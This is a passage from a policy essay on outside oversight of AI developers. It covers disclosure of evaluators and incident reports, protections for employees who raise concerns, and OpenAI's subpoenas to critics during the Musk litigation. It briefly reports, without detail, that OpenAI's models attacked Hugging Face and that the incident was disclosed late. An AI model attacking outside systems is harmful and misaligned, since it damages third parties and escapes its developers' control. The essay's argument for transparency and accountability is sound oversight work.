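The company could easily fill this gap. A statute could make every developer publish the name of its outside evaluator, the dates of the test and the kind of access the evaluator had. This record would serve the same purpose as a factory's discharge report, and would reveal nothing about how to build a weapon or steal a model. Full test results are harder to publish safely, but an approved organisation or an auditor could read them under a duty of confidentiality and say publicly whether the company had done what it promised.

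Critics also need the incident reports that SB 53 keeps confidential, because an accident may be the first sign that a safeguard was missing. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The company kept another incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. The state could publish each report after a fixed delay and remove any details that would help an attacker.

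Companies warn outsiders about danger when it suits them. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and shared its concerns with 12 technology and finance companies and about 40 other organisations. Scorah and Petras (2026) report in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that none of these was a civil society group. Anthropic had a practical reason for its choice, since these organisations could repair vulnerable software. But a watchdog that learns of a danger months later can't check whether the company kept its promises at the time.

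Employees and evaluators could tell critics more if it were safe to do so. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator looking into the Hugging Face attack. The company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They dispute this and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Whoever is right, an employee at Larkfield who read about the case might decide not to call the evaluator, let alone the watchdog.

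Scorah and Petras propose secure channels between worried employees and people who can act on their information, such as state attorneys general and public interest lawyers. These channels would work better if the law protected employees who used them. Otherwise, Larkfield could treat a call about the cancelled test as a leak of trade secrets.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Critics also need protection. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Encode's Nathan Calvin. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time employees and was working on SB 53. OpenAI was in litigation with Elon Musk over its plan to restructure, but neither Calvin nor Encode was a party to the case.

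OpenAI asked Calvin for all his private communications about SB 53, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project received a similar demand, which he said amounted in practice to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

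Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company subpoenaed Encode because it had backed Musk in the lawsuit without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon also said that subpoenas are a normal way to gather evidence and that using a sheriff to deliver them is standard (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was to find out who funded the groups and whether those backers held stakes in rivals (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

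The groups denied any link to Musk. Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would not hand over any documents. By October 2025 it had heard nothing more. Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He suspected that the company wanted to bury his group in paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding on its restructuring. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was out to get the company but wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

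OpenAI's question about funding was fair, particularly for Encode, which had taken a position in the case. It is harder to see why the company needed Calvin's messages about a state bill or the names of the journalists Johnston had spoken to. Whatever the company intended, people may stop talking to a developer's critics if they fear the developer will learn their names.

Judges can limit such demands. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that at the end of August 2025 a magistrate judge in the Musk case stopped OpenAI, for the time being, from seeking more evidence about Musk's offer to buy the company and any part Meta played in it. Federal rules also forbid lawyers to impose an undue burden on people they subpoena. But a small group must usually pay a lawyer to object before a judge will consider the matter.

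Wider standing would increase this risk. If a watchdog brought a citizen suit against Larkfield instead of complaining to the Attorney General, it would become a party to the case, and Larkfield could demand its documents and question its staff. A statute could limit those demands to evidence about the missing test, and make a company pay the group's legal costs if a judge found a demand excessive. The group could answer the fair question about rivals by giving the judge a confidential list of its main funders, so Larkfield would not need its emails.
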